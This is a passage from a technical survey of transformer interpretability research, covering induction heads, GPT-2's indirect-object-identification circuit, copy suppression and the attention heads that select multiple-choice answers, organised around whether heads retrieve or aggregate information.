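Ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads showed that they accounted for almost all of the gain. The researchers kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed, so the results measure the effect of each head's output but not its influence on where later heads attended. They considered the evidence suggestive in small models with MLP layers, because MLPs can combine several heads' outputs in ways that ablating one head at a time misses.

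*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested the first layer's role in a trained two-layer model by cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output while leaving the induction heads' inputs intact. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first layer contributed almost entirely through what it supplied to the second layer.

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads produce most learning from context in large models was based on correlation and on analogy with small models. For their largest models, they had no ablations and at most 15 snapshots of each training run. Induction heads formed as these models got better at learning from context, but other circuits that combine heads could have formed at the same time.

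Later ablations gave mixed results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models. On repeated random text, the models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of repetition. The losses were smallest in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, where other heads evidently compensate.

MLPs may also contribute to copying. In the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) separates two abilities that the original hypothesis treated as one. In all three kinds of model it compared, removing induction heads reduced the general benefit of a longer context more than removing *function-vector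 heads*, which carry a representation of the task. Performance on tasks specified by a few examples suffered more when function-vector heads were removed.

### What the simple circuit leaves out

Even in small models, the two-head circuit is incomplete. Causal scrubbing tests a whole account of a circuit at once. Researchers specify which inputs each part should need, then replace all the other inputs with activations from unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

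One such test used a model with two attention layers of eight heads each, on tokens after which induction tends to help. Giving its two induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of the lost performance returned when they restricted the heads' inputs to those in the simple circuit. In that circuit, the induction head's query and value come only from the token at their own position, and its key comes only from the previous-token head. Restricting the value restored 90% of the lost performance, restricting the key restored 79%, and restricting the query restored 51%. Restricting all three together restored only 35%.

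The account restored more, 76%, when it let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens and on the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, and allowing for them in the query raised the figure to 86%.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found something similar in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with an exact one-step shift kept 99% of that head's contribution. Replacing the induction head's attention with attention to exact one-token matches, defaulting to the first token, kept only about 65% of its contribution. Including matches on two consecutive tokens added another 10%.

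A real induction head can therefore match a short phrase, and so distinguish "Dr Maro" from "Uncle Maro". For this, its query has to combine the current token with the ones just before it. This small amount of aggregation happens before the head retrieves anything.

### Why one attention layer cannot do this cheaply

The previous-token head is necessary because a single attention layer scores each position without knowing which token came before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this obstacle into a lower bound. Consider the sequence

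$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \ldots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

Each $f_i$ is 0 or 1. One of the $e_i$ is a question mark and the rest are 0. The sequence ends with a second question mark, and the model must output the bit that followed the first.

Suppose Alice knows all the bits $f_i$, and Bob knows only where the earlier question mark is. In a one-layer model, each bit's contribution to a head's sum depends on the bit's value, its position and the final query, but not on the token beside it. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of all the bits without knowing which one Bob needs. For each head, she sends him their weighted average and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contributions of the other tokens, runs the rest of the model and gets the answer.

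Bob could have needed any of the $k$ bits, so Alice's message must be at least $k$ bits long. With $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision, her message has a length proportional to $hmp$. Since the sequence has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, it follows that

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows like $\log n$. If the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the lower bound for one layer rises a thousandfold, while the precision needed with two layers roughly doubles.

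The proof treats a one-layer head's output as a fixed-size summary of the bits, made without the information that identifies the right bit. In the two-layer circuit, the previous-token head first attaches that information to each bit, so the induction head can select the right one.

The bound is too weak to explain why ordinary one-layer models fail. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits of precision, their $hmp$ is about 147,000, while a sequence of 8,192 tokens in Sanford and colleagues' task contains only about 4,000 hidden bits. The theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that size, but training didn't produce one.

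### When the head counts

So far we have assumed that A occurred only once before. If it has occurred many times with different successors, an induction head that matches on A gives weight to all of them. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) showed that the head's output can then estimate how often each successor follows A.

They trained small Transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The chains had two or three possible tokens, and each sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so a model had to estimate them from the context.

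In their construction, the first layer gives each position $j$ a copy of the preceding token, $x_{j-1}$. Let $e_x$ be a vector with a 1 in the place for token $x$ and 0 elsewhere. Apart from constant scaling, the induction head's score for position $j$ is

$$s_{tj} = c\; e_{x_t}^\top e_{x_{j-1}}$$

This equals $c$ if the token before position $j$ matches the current token, and 0 otherwise. As $c$ grows, the softmax spreads all the weight evenly over the $N$ matching positions, and the head's output approaches

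$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j:\,x_{j-1}=x_t} e_{x_j}$$

If token 2 has occurred ten times, followed six times by token 1, once by another 2 and three times by token 3, the output is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The best estimate adds one to each count to allow for the small number of observations, which gives (0.54, 0.15, 0.31). The two estimates converge as the text grows. If token 2 has occurred only once, the formula without the added counts copies that token's single successor, as in the memo.

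Trained two-layer models came close to the best possible predictions, and their attention matched the construction. One-layer models did not reach this solution. The number of matches grows with the length of the text, so the head no longer satisfies the small-set limit. Its query still determines which positions it averages, so it selects and aggregates in the same step. This fits the within-head claim closely, but it is evidence against a strict version of the between-head claim, because a head with fixed parameters can copy one token in one text and average hundreds in another.

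Counting is also less sensitive to attention dilution than copying is. Suppose each match scores 8 higher than every other token in a 1,000-token text. A single match gets about 75% of the attention weight, and the rest goes to irrelevant positions. Ten matches together get about 97%. A head whose scores are too weak for reliable copying may therefore still estimate frequencies well.

The models learned aggregation before selection. At first they gave every token the same probability. Then they predicted from the overall frequency of each token in the context, regardless of the current token, which is aggregation without a query. After a long plateau, they switched quickly to counting only the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

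The intermediate stage seems to have slowed the models' learning. Edelman and colleagues trained other models on chains whose overall frequencies carried no useful information. These models learned to count successors much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

Attention-only models with three heads per layer went on to learn sequences in which the next token depends on the last two. Models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from counts of which tokens had followed the last token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough, in principle, to model sequences in which the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

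### Choosing among several successors

Averaging over all successors is the right strategy when only the current token matters, but in ordinary text the right successor often depends on the wider context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* gives the example of someone who visits San Antonio and San Francisco, sees the Alamo in the first, and later mentions how much they liked "San". An induction head that only counts what followed "San" earlier would give both cities equal weight.

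The study ran controlled tests on three Qwen2.5 models. It arranged the same eight random tokens in four different orders to make four chunks, repeated each chunk eight times, and shuffled them. A token could therefore have several successors, so predicting the next token required identifying the current chunk.

The paper found two kinds of induction head. Static heads, in earlier layers, spread their attention over successors from every kind of chunk. Adaptive heads, in later layers, increasingly favoured successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adaptive head also preferred the right continuation across 32 natural-language prompts like the San Antonio sentence, while a static head showed no preference.

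The ablation of all induction heads, described earlier, showed that these heads matter to the task, but not how the adaptive ones select. The study therefore trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a head's output, to detect whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the previous one. Probes on several heads were over 90% accurate. Some of these *context-matching heads* attended to the previous token, and others to a longer run of preceding tokens.

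One of them, in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. After it was zeroed, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but that induction head almost completely lost its preference for those from the right kind of chunk. Presumably other heads still supplied the preceding token's identity, and the zeroed head had supplied the wider context. A head that looks back only one step can supply wider context if earlier layers have already passed information from further back to the previous position.

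Removing all the context-matching heads lowered accuracy sharply in all three models, and by much more than removing the same number of random heads. The between-head claim has better support here, because context-matching heads collect recent tokens into a vector that induction heads use to select a successor. But the collected context is local, and much narrower than a summary of the whole text. The probes show only that a head's output contains information about the chunk, so the evidence that the model uses this information comes from the ablations.

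### Copying whole words

In the memo, each name was one token. Real names and long words often consist of several tokens, which a head could copy token by token or as a unit. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of head.

They used activation patching on prompts that contained a sequence of random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens. The prompt then repeated the random tokens and ended with the first token of the name. They copied one head's output at the last random token, just before the name, into a run whose first half was different. If the patch raised the probability of the name's *second* token, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. To find ordinary token-level heads, they measured the effect on the first of several random tokens. Few heads ranked near the top on both measures.

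The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-level heads attend to "window", while its *concept-level induction heads* attend to "ane". This last token is the only one of the three where a left-to-right model can have collected information from the whole word, and earlier research had found that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

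Feucht and colleagues then gave the model lists of ten words to copy or transform, and replaced the outputs of groups of heads with their averages. Without the top concept-level heads, the model became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but still copied nonsense tokens. Without the top token-level heads, it failed to copy nonsense tokens but could still translate. Either group alone was enough to copy English words. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the results for Pythia-6.9B's token-level heads were less clear.

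With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. It dropped a short aside, changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase, but kept the meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent list comprehension. The remaining heads carried enough of the meaning for the models to restate it.

Concept-level heads also retrieve, but the vector they fetch already combines several tokens into a summary of the whole word, whereas token-level heads fetch a piece of the word. This difference supports the between-head claim only indirectly, because the experiments identify the heads that fetch the summary but not the components that build it, which may include MLP layers. Some heads also don't fit neatly into either group. For example, the third-strongest token-level head in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words. These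 experiments don't test the general claim about all sequence mixers, because they use only Transformers.

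## How does the name-mover circuit fit the split?

An induction head favours whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Some sentences instead require a model to avoid a word that has occurred twice:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The natural next word is "Mary". To predict it, a model can find the names, detect that "John" occurs twice, and output the other name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes such sentences. It identifies a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The best-known class, the name-mover heads, copies "Mary" to the output, which is a clear case of retrieval, but other classes are harder to classify as retrieval or aggregation.

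The main measure is the *logit difference*, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not whether it affects the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised *path patching* to separate the two. They run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both. They then rerun the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the other version and holding all other heads at their original outputs. They record the input that a chosen destination would receive. In a final run, they give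 the destination this recorded input and recompute the later layers. The fall in the logit difference measures how much the path from the head to the destination contributes.

Wang and colleagues first used this method with the output as the destination and found the name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the destination and kept working backwards until they had the circuit below. In the head labels, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

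| Class | Heads | Role in the example | Place in the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position | Retrieval of a position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it | Neither: a fixed choice of one position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and help locate the first "John" | Retrieval of a position |
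| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" | Disputed |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its score | Retrieval |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are missing | Mostly retrieval |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores | Disputed |

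The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

An induction head that attends to "went" would normally raise the score of "went". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" has occurred before and where it occurred. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found that the strongest match in head 5.5 was between "names" in the query and "token followed a name" in the key. Removing these two features from the computation destroyed the induction pattern. That match alone can't distinguish "went" from "and", which also follows a name, so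 the head must need further information to find the right place.

No class of heads in the table condenses many positions into a summary. This is weak evidence on whether GPT-2 small aggregates, because the method removes most signs of aggregation. When Wang and colleagues knock out a head, they replace its output with its average output over sentences that follow the same template but each contain three different names. The average keeps whatever those sentences have in common, including the grammar that makes a name likely after "gave a drink to". The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally. The circuit therefore explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name.

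### How complete is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. The first, *faithfulness*, measures how close the model stays to its full performance when all heads outside the circuit are knocked out. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative name movers did about as well, so passing this test doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

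The more demanding *completeness* criterion requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike even when the same heads are removed from both. They did when Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads or random sets. But a search for the sets that would make their performance differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

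An exhaustive search was impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested every subset of a pool of 14 heads on the same task, intervening only at the final token. Even this took 33.6 million interventions per model.

A circuit is *minimal* if every head in it is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, after removing that set, removing the head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Some heads only just met this threshold.

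The tests left all the MLP layers intact. GPT-2 small could still do the task when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of them were. The circuit is good evidence about what its main heads do, but it isn't a full account of how the model solves the task.

### Do S-inhibition heads only steer a retrieval?

S-inhibition heads put about half their attention from the final "to" on the second "John". The information they copy from there changes the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched all four routes from these heads to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

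The heads carry two signals: the identity of "John" and the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit a sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary". The token signal $t$ is 1 if it identifies "John", 0 if it identifies an unrelated name and −1 if it identifies "Mary". When both signals were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16 and the name movers copied "John". The position signal matters more than the token signal. It seems to encode relative position, since adding text before the sentence had no effect.

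A defender of the split can reply that all this is still retrieval, because retrieval requires a query and S-inhibition heads help to build one. If so, the effect of these heads should pass through the name movers' attention, and it largely does. The two signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

The reply therefore works for S-inhibition heads, but it makes the split less informative. Thirteen of the 26 heads (the duplicate-token, previous-token, induction and S-inhibition heads) help to build the query, and they have mostly determined the choice of "Mary" before a name mover attends to it. The formal version of the split takes the query as given, so it omits this half of the circuit.

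The query also avoids names that have occurred twice, a rule that the word "retrieval" doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues exploited this rule by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

### Heads that lower a word's score

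Negative name movers can't be explained as steering in the same way. They attend to names much as name movers do, but they lower the names' scores, including that of "Mary". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct answer, "war", more likely.

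McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. They let the head act only on earlier tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only by lowering those tokens' scores. The restricted head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss came directly through the output scores, not through later heads. The defender's reply therefore fails here, because there is no later retrieval for the head to steer. The within-head claim still holds, because the head selects positions with a query and subtracting what it finds is a linear operation. But calling this retrieval misses the purpose of the lookup. The query already contains the prediction of "love", so attending to the earlier "love" mainly confirms that the word has occurred. The head then uses this fact to reject "love" as a candidate.

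Copy suppression also helps to explain why the circuit still works when heads are removed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With less support for "Mary", the negative name movers suppressed it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to this reduced suppression. Backup name movers also compensate, but they do so by attending more to a name when the name movers stop copying it. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, but the rest are more varied, and one lowers the repeated name's score.

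It is less clear why a model would learn to lower the score of a right answer. Suppression may limit overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, though McDougall and colleagues note that this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

Training records give more direct evidence that copying isn't enough. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, on the same naming task. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred "John" and chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing, while its general language predictions were still improving.

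A set of heads was already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name at its first occurrence in these heads' inputs, the heads' output changed to match. At that point, the head that would later suppress the repeated name put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John", compared with 93% by the end of training.

They then gave the early model the later version of this one head. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across three model sizes, the transplant recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement in logit difference from full training. The early models could retrieve a name, but not the right one, and a separate operation corrected much of the error. Other changes during training must account for the rest.

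### The same heads in another task

The circuit would be weak evidence about language models in general if it worked only on sentences about Mary and John. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first reproduced it in the larger GPT-2 medium and then studied a different task. The model reads a solved example, followed by a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of the pencil.

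Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same in both tasks. The same mover heads copied the answer, and duplicate-token and induction heads again detected a repeated word, here "pencil". The main difference was in how the model built the query. Instead of S-inhibition heads, it used three *content gatherer heads*, which bring "color" and "pencil" from the question to the final position. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours.

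Content gatherers combine a few selected words into one vector, which the movers then use to find the answer. This fits the split better than inhibition does, because the model aggregates before it retrieves. However, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues used this weakness to test steering and suppression separately. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they forced the three inhibition heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours, to 78.1% when they forced the negative mover head to do so instead, and to 93.7% when they made both changes.

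Intervening on the inhibition heads made the movers attend less to the wrong colours, as expected under the steering reply. The negative mover instead lowered the scores of the colours it attended to. It is in layer 19, after most of the important movers, so it couldn't have guided those movers' attention. These results show what the heads can do when researchers supply the wrong options, but they don't show that GPT-2 medium could have found those options itself.

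### A solution that needs little retrieval

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) asked how small a circuit could solve the underlying task. Adhikari replaced the sentence with six symbols: a start marker, two names, one of those names again, a middle marker and the answer. Tiny models without MLP layers were then trained on every combination of six names.

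One layer with one head failed. It gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. One layer with two heads solved the task perfectly. The first head attended about equally to the first two names and added them together. The second put about half its attention on the repeated name, and its output mostly represented the right name minus the wrong one. Roughly, then, the answer comes from an addition:

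$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2 \times \text{Mary}$$

The first head attended to its positions almost regardless of which names were there, so it aggregated. The second head also relied partly on position. No head had to pick out "Mary" by its content the way a name mover does. The puzzle can therefore be solved by adding and subtracting names, with little or no retrieval as defined here.

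The shortcut depends on the fixed format, in which the repeated name always comes third. When Adhikari trained the same model without information about position, its accuracy was only about 70%. GPT-2 small has to handle names in many places, so it can't rely on fixed positions to the same extent. A two-layer model with one head per layer also solved the symbolic task, but by a different method. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's query eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy, and removing its contribution to the value eliminated about 93%. The division of labour therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task, even for this small puzzle.

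### Write, then read

An alternative account divides the circuit by when each operation happens. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) propose that many lookups have two stages. First, heads apply the same local rule at every position and write the results as tags. Then heads read those tags according to what the current context requires.

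In the example, previous-token heads mark "went" as following "John", and would do so even if "John" never appeared again. Duplicate-token heads mark the second "John" as a repetition. The model doesn't need these tags to choose a name until the final "to".

Adler and colleagues based this proposal on a statistical comparison. For each head in GPT-2 small, they measured the average attention each kind of token gives to every other kind in web text. They used these averages to predict the head's typical output, then ranked all 144 heads by how far their actual output departed from the prediction. A high-ranking head depends on context in a way these averages can't capture.

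The three name movers ranked 11th, 12th and 18th, and two induction heads from the circuit ranked 9th and 15th. The duplicate-token heads were near the bottom, along with several previous-token heads. We would expect this pattern if the first stage follows uniform rules and the second depends on context.

"Retrieve, then aggregate" classifies a head by whether it draws on a few positions chosen by a query or combines many into a summary. "Write, then read" classifies it by whether it follows a general rule (a writer) or responds to a particular need (a reader). A previous-token head is plainly a writer, but it doesn't clearly retrieve or aggregate. A duplicate-token head is a writer that retrieves, because its query matches an earlier copy of the token. A head that summarised every sentence at its full stop would be a writer that aggregates.

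The order of the steps also differs. In the formal version of the split, the model selects positions for the current query and then condenses their contents, whereas in the alternative it does much of the work before it has that query. The name circuit is closer to the alternative, since the model writes the tag at the second "John", four tokens before the final "to", where it uses the tag.

The evidence for the first stage is uneven. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) tested whether the circuit's duplicate-token heads respond only to repeated words. Head 0.1 did so reliably, with false alarms for at most 4% of new tokens in contexts of up to 180 different tokens. Head 3.0 gave a false alarm every time, as did ordinary control heads, and Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends to earlier text in general.

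Head 3.0 may still help with names, because in Balogh's matched sentences it attended 51 times as strongly to the earlier copy of a repeated word as to a random earlier position when nothing was repeated. Such heads also do more than detect repetition. Head 3.0, head 0.1 and two other early heads all attend strongly to repeated words, but replacing their outputs with their averages made predictions worse on sentences both with and without repeated words.

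The ranking also doesn't fully fit the two-stage account. Five of the seven highest-ranked heads are in layers 1 and 2 and move information about position, so early heads aren't always predictable from average behaviour. Previous-token heads rank low partly because the score averages over many contexts before making the comparison, even though those averages predict their attention badly in any single context. The four previous-token heads that Adler and colleagues identify near the bottom don't include 2.2 or 4.11, the two in the name circuit.

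The connections between heads offer some independent support. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found that heads in GPT-2's first two layers mostly send information to many later heads, while those in the middle and later layers mostly receive it. Head 4.11 was the strongest source of information for the keys of every induction head, as the write-then-read account predicts. But part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the first layer has no earlier heads to receive from and the last has no later ones to send to.

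S-inhibition heads are still hard to fit into either account. They read the tag at the second "John" and write the result at the final "to", where the name movers read it. A two-stage description has to count them as readers, writers or both. The four S-inhibition heads and the two negative name movers all fall outside the twenty highest-ranked heads, although all six respond to what happens in the current sentence.

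## How do models summarise segments of a prompt and then select one?

The name-mover circuit has no heads that summarise, and its sentences hardly call for any, because each name is a single token. The options in a multiple-choice question are often longer:

```
Where do salmon lay their eggs?
A. Open ocean
B. River gravel
C. Coral reef
D. Lake ice
Answer:
```

The next token should be "B". To predict it, a model has to know that salmon lay their eggs in river gravel and then find the letter in front of that phrase.

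*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) traced the second step in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Smaller versions of the model lacked the separate skill of finding the correct answer's letter. Chinchilla 7B scored 26%, about what guessing achieves, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead. Chinchilla 70B scored 68% with letters and 65% with answer texts.

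### Fetching the letter in two steps

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the right letter's score relative to the other three. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

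Some of these heads attend to all four letters about equally, and others favour one letter whatever the answer is. The *correct-letter heads* attend from the final token to the correct label and copy it to the output.

A correct-letter head can't identify the right option from the labels alone, because information in a Transformer only moves forwards. The vector at "B" therefore contains nothing about "River gravel", which comes after it. Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to trace the missing information to *content gatherers*, heads that attend from the final token to the end of the right option's text, here "gravel". Their output changes the correct-letter heads' queries. The most important content gatherer, head 24.18 (head 18 in layer 24), had little direct effect on the letters' scores but a large total effect.

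The correct-letter heads seem to find the label partly by its position in the list, such as "second item", and partly by features specific to the usual letters, A to D. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

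Both kinds of head retrieve, since each uses a query to pick out one place in the prompt. The circuit also depends on aggregation, because the vector at "gravel" can stand for option B only if it already represents the whole phrase. Lieberum and colleagues did not determine how the vector comes to represent the phrase.

### Condensing each option into its newline

Bick and colleagues (2025) found heads in Llama-3.1-8B that condense whole options. At the newline that ends option B ("B. River gravel"), a *Gather Head* (16.22) attends to the option's tokens and adds a weighted sum of their values to the newline's vector. It does the same at the end of the other three options. In the next layer, an *Aggregate Head* (17.24) attends from the end of the prompt to the four newlines, puts most of its weight on the one after "River gravel", and copies information from there that raises the score of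 "B".

If we leave out what the newlines' vectors already contained, the two steps are

$$g_i = \sum_{j \in \text{option } i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad r = \sum_{i=1}^{4} b_i\, W g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the summary of option $i$, the weights $b_i$ come from the Aggregate Head's QK circuit, and $W$ stands for its OV circuit. A newline comes after both the letter and the phrase, so its vector can hold both. The Aggregate Head can then match on the phrase and copy the letter in one step, whereas Chinchilla's circuit needs two.

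Condensing also makes the selection easier. Suppose B's newline scores 5 higher than the other three, and all other tokens score low enough to ignore. B's newline then gets 98% of the weight, whereas it would get 13% with the same lead over 999 other tokens. This works only if the Aggregate Head reliably gives ordinary words low scores.

The names of the two heads are misleading. The Gather Head aggregates a segment's tokens into one vector, and it attends to its own segment regardless of the question. The Aggregate Head does most of the retrieval, because it selects one of several summaries. It still computes a weighted sum, so if its attention is divided between B and D, it raises the scores of both letters.

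| Head | Attends from | Attends to | Main operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content gatherer (Chinchilla) | The final token | The end of the right option's text | Retrieval |
| Correct-letter head (Chinchilla) | The final token | The right option's letter | Retrieval |
| Gather Head (Llama) | The newline after each option | The tokens of that option | Aggregation |
| Aggregate Head (Llama) | The final token | The newline after the right option | Mostly retrieval |

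Aggregation therefore comes before retrieval here, which reverses the order in the formal version of the split. This order fits the "write, then read" account better, because a Gather Head writes a summary at every newline and the Aggregate Head later reads the relevant one.

Bick and colleagues treat content gatherers as an earlier example of Gather Heads, but the two do different jobs. A content gatherer acts at the final token and selects one option, while a Gather Head acts at every newline and condenses each option without selecting any. The Aggregate Head's role has better support. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) mentions an earlier study that found "select-and-copy" heads, which attend to the newline after the correct option when the question comes first.

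### Two heads in a pruned model

To find the two heads, Bick and colleagues removed Llama's layers one by one, starting from the last. Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell steadily, but MMLU accuracy held up until they removed layer 17, when it dropped sharply. Keeping layers 0 to 17 gave them the pruned model described earlier, with about 4 billion parameters. They then removed each of its layers separately. Removing layer 16 or 17 lowered MMLU accuracy a lot but scores on the knowledge tests only slightly.

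Zeroing single heads in these two layers led them to the pair from the earlier ablation example:

| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gather Head and Aggregate Head | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate Head only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather Head only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Neither head was useful without the other, as expected if they carry out successive steps of one process. These scores don't show what the steps are, so Bick and colleagues also restricted where the heads could attend. The Gather Head could attend only within each option, and the Aggregate Head only to the options' final tokens. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so the proposed pattern is sufficient in these two layers. But the experiment left layers 0 to 15 intact, and heads there may have written much of each summary before the Gather Head added to it.

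Bick and colleagues also conclude that MMLU mainly tests retrieval, because the minimal model did well on it but badly on the knowledge tests. This doesn't follow, because nothing in the example question reveals where salmon lay their eggs, so retrieval from the prompt can't supply the answer. A model that scores 66% on such questions must still have a good deal of knowledge. The knowledge tests compare the probabilities of full answer texts, so the model may have done badly on them because pruning removed the layers that turn knowledge into those probabilities.

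The stable 39% is also weak evidence that the two heads contribute nothing to knowledge. Two of the six tests offer two options and the others mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 33% on average, only about six points below the minimal model's score.

Pruning has another drawback. Removing layers from the end is a poor way to find the two heads when other layers separate them. Bick and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest activation patching for such cases.

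Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found the same Aggregate Head by patching unpruned models. They studied questions that a Llama 3 model answered correctly until they added a misleading passage to the prompt. They then replaced each component's output with its output from a run without the passage. Replacing the output of head 17.24 had the largest effect, raising the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points. Replacing only the head's attention weights raised the probability by 42 points. Most of the head's influence on the answer therefore comes from where it attends. It copies whichever option it attends to, right or wrong, which supports classifying it as a retriever.

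### A task that needs no stored facts

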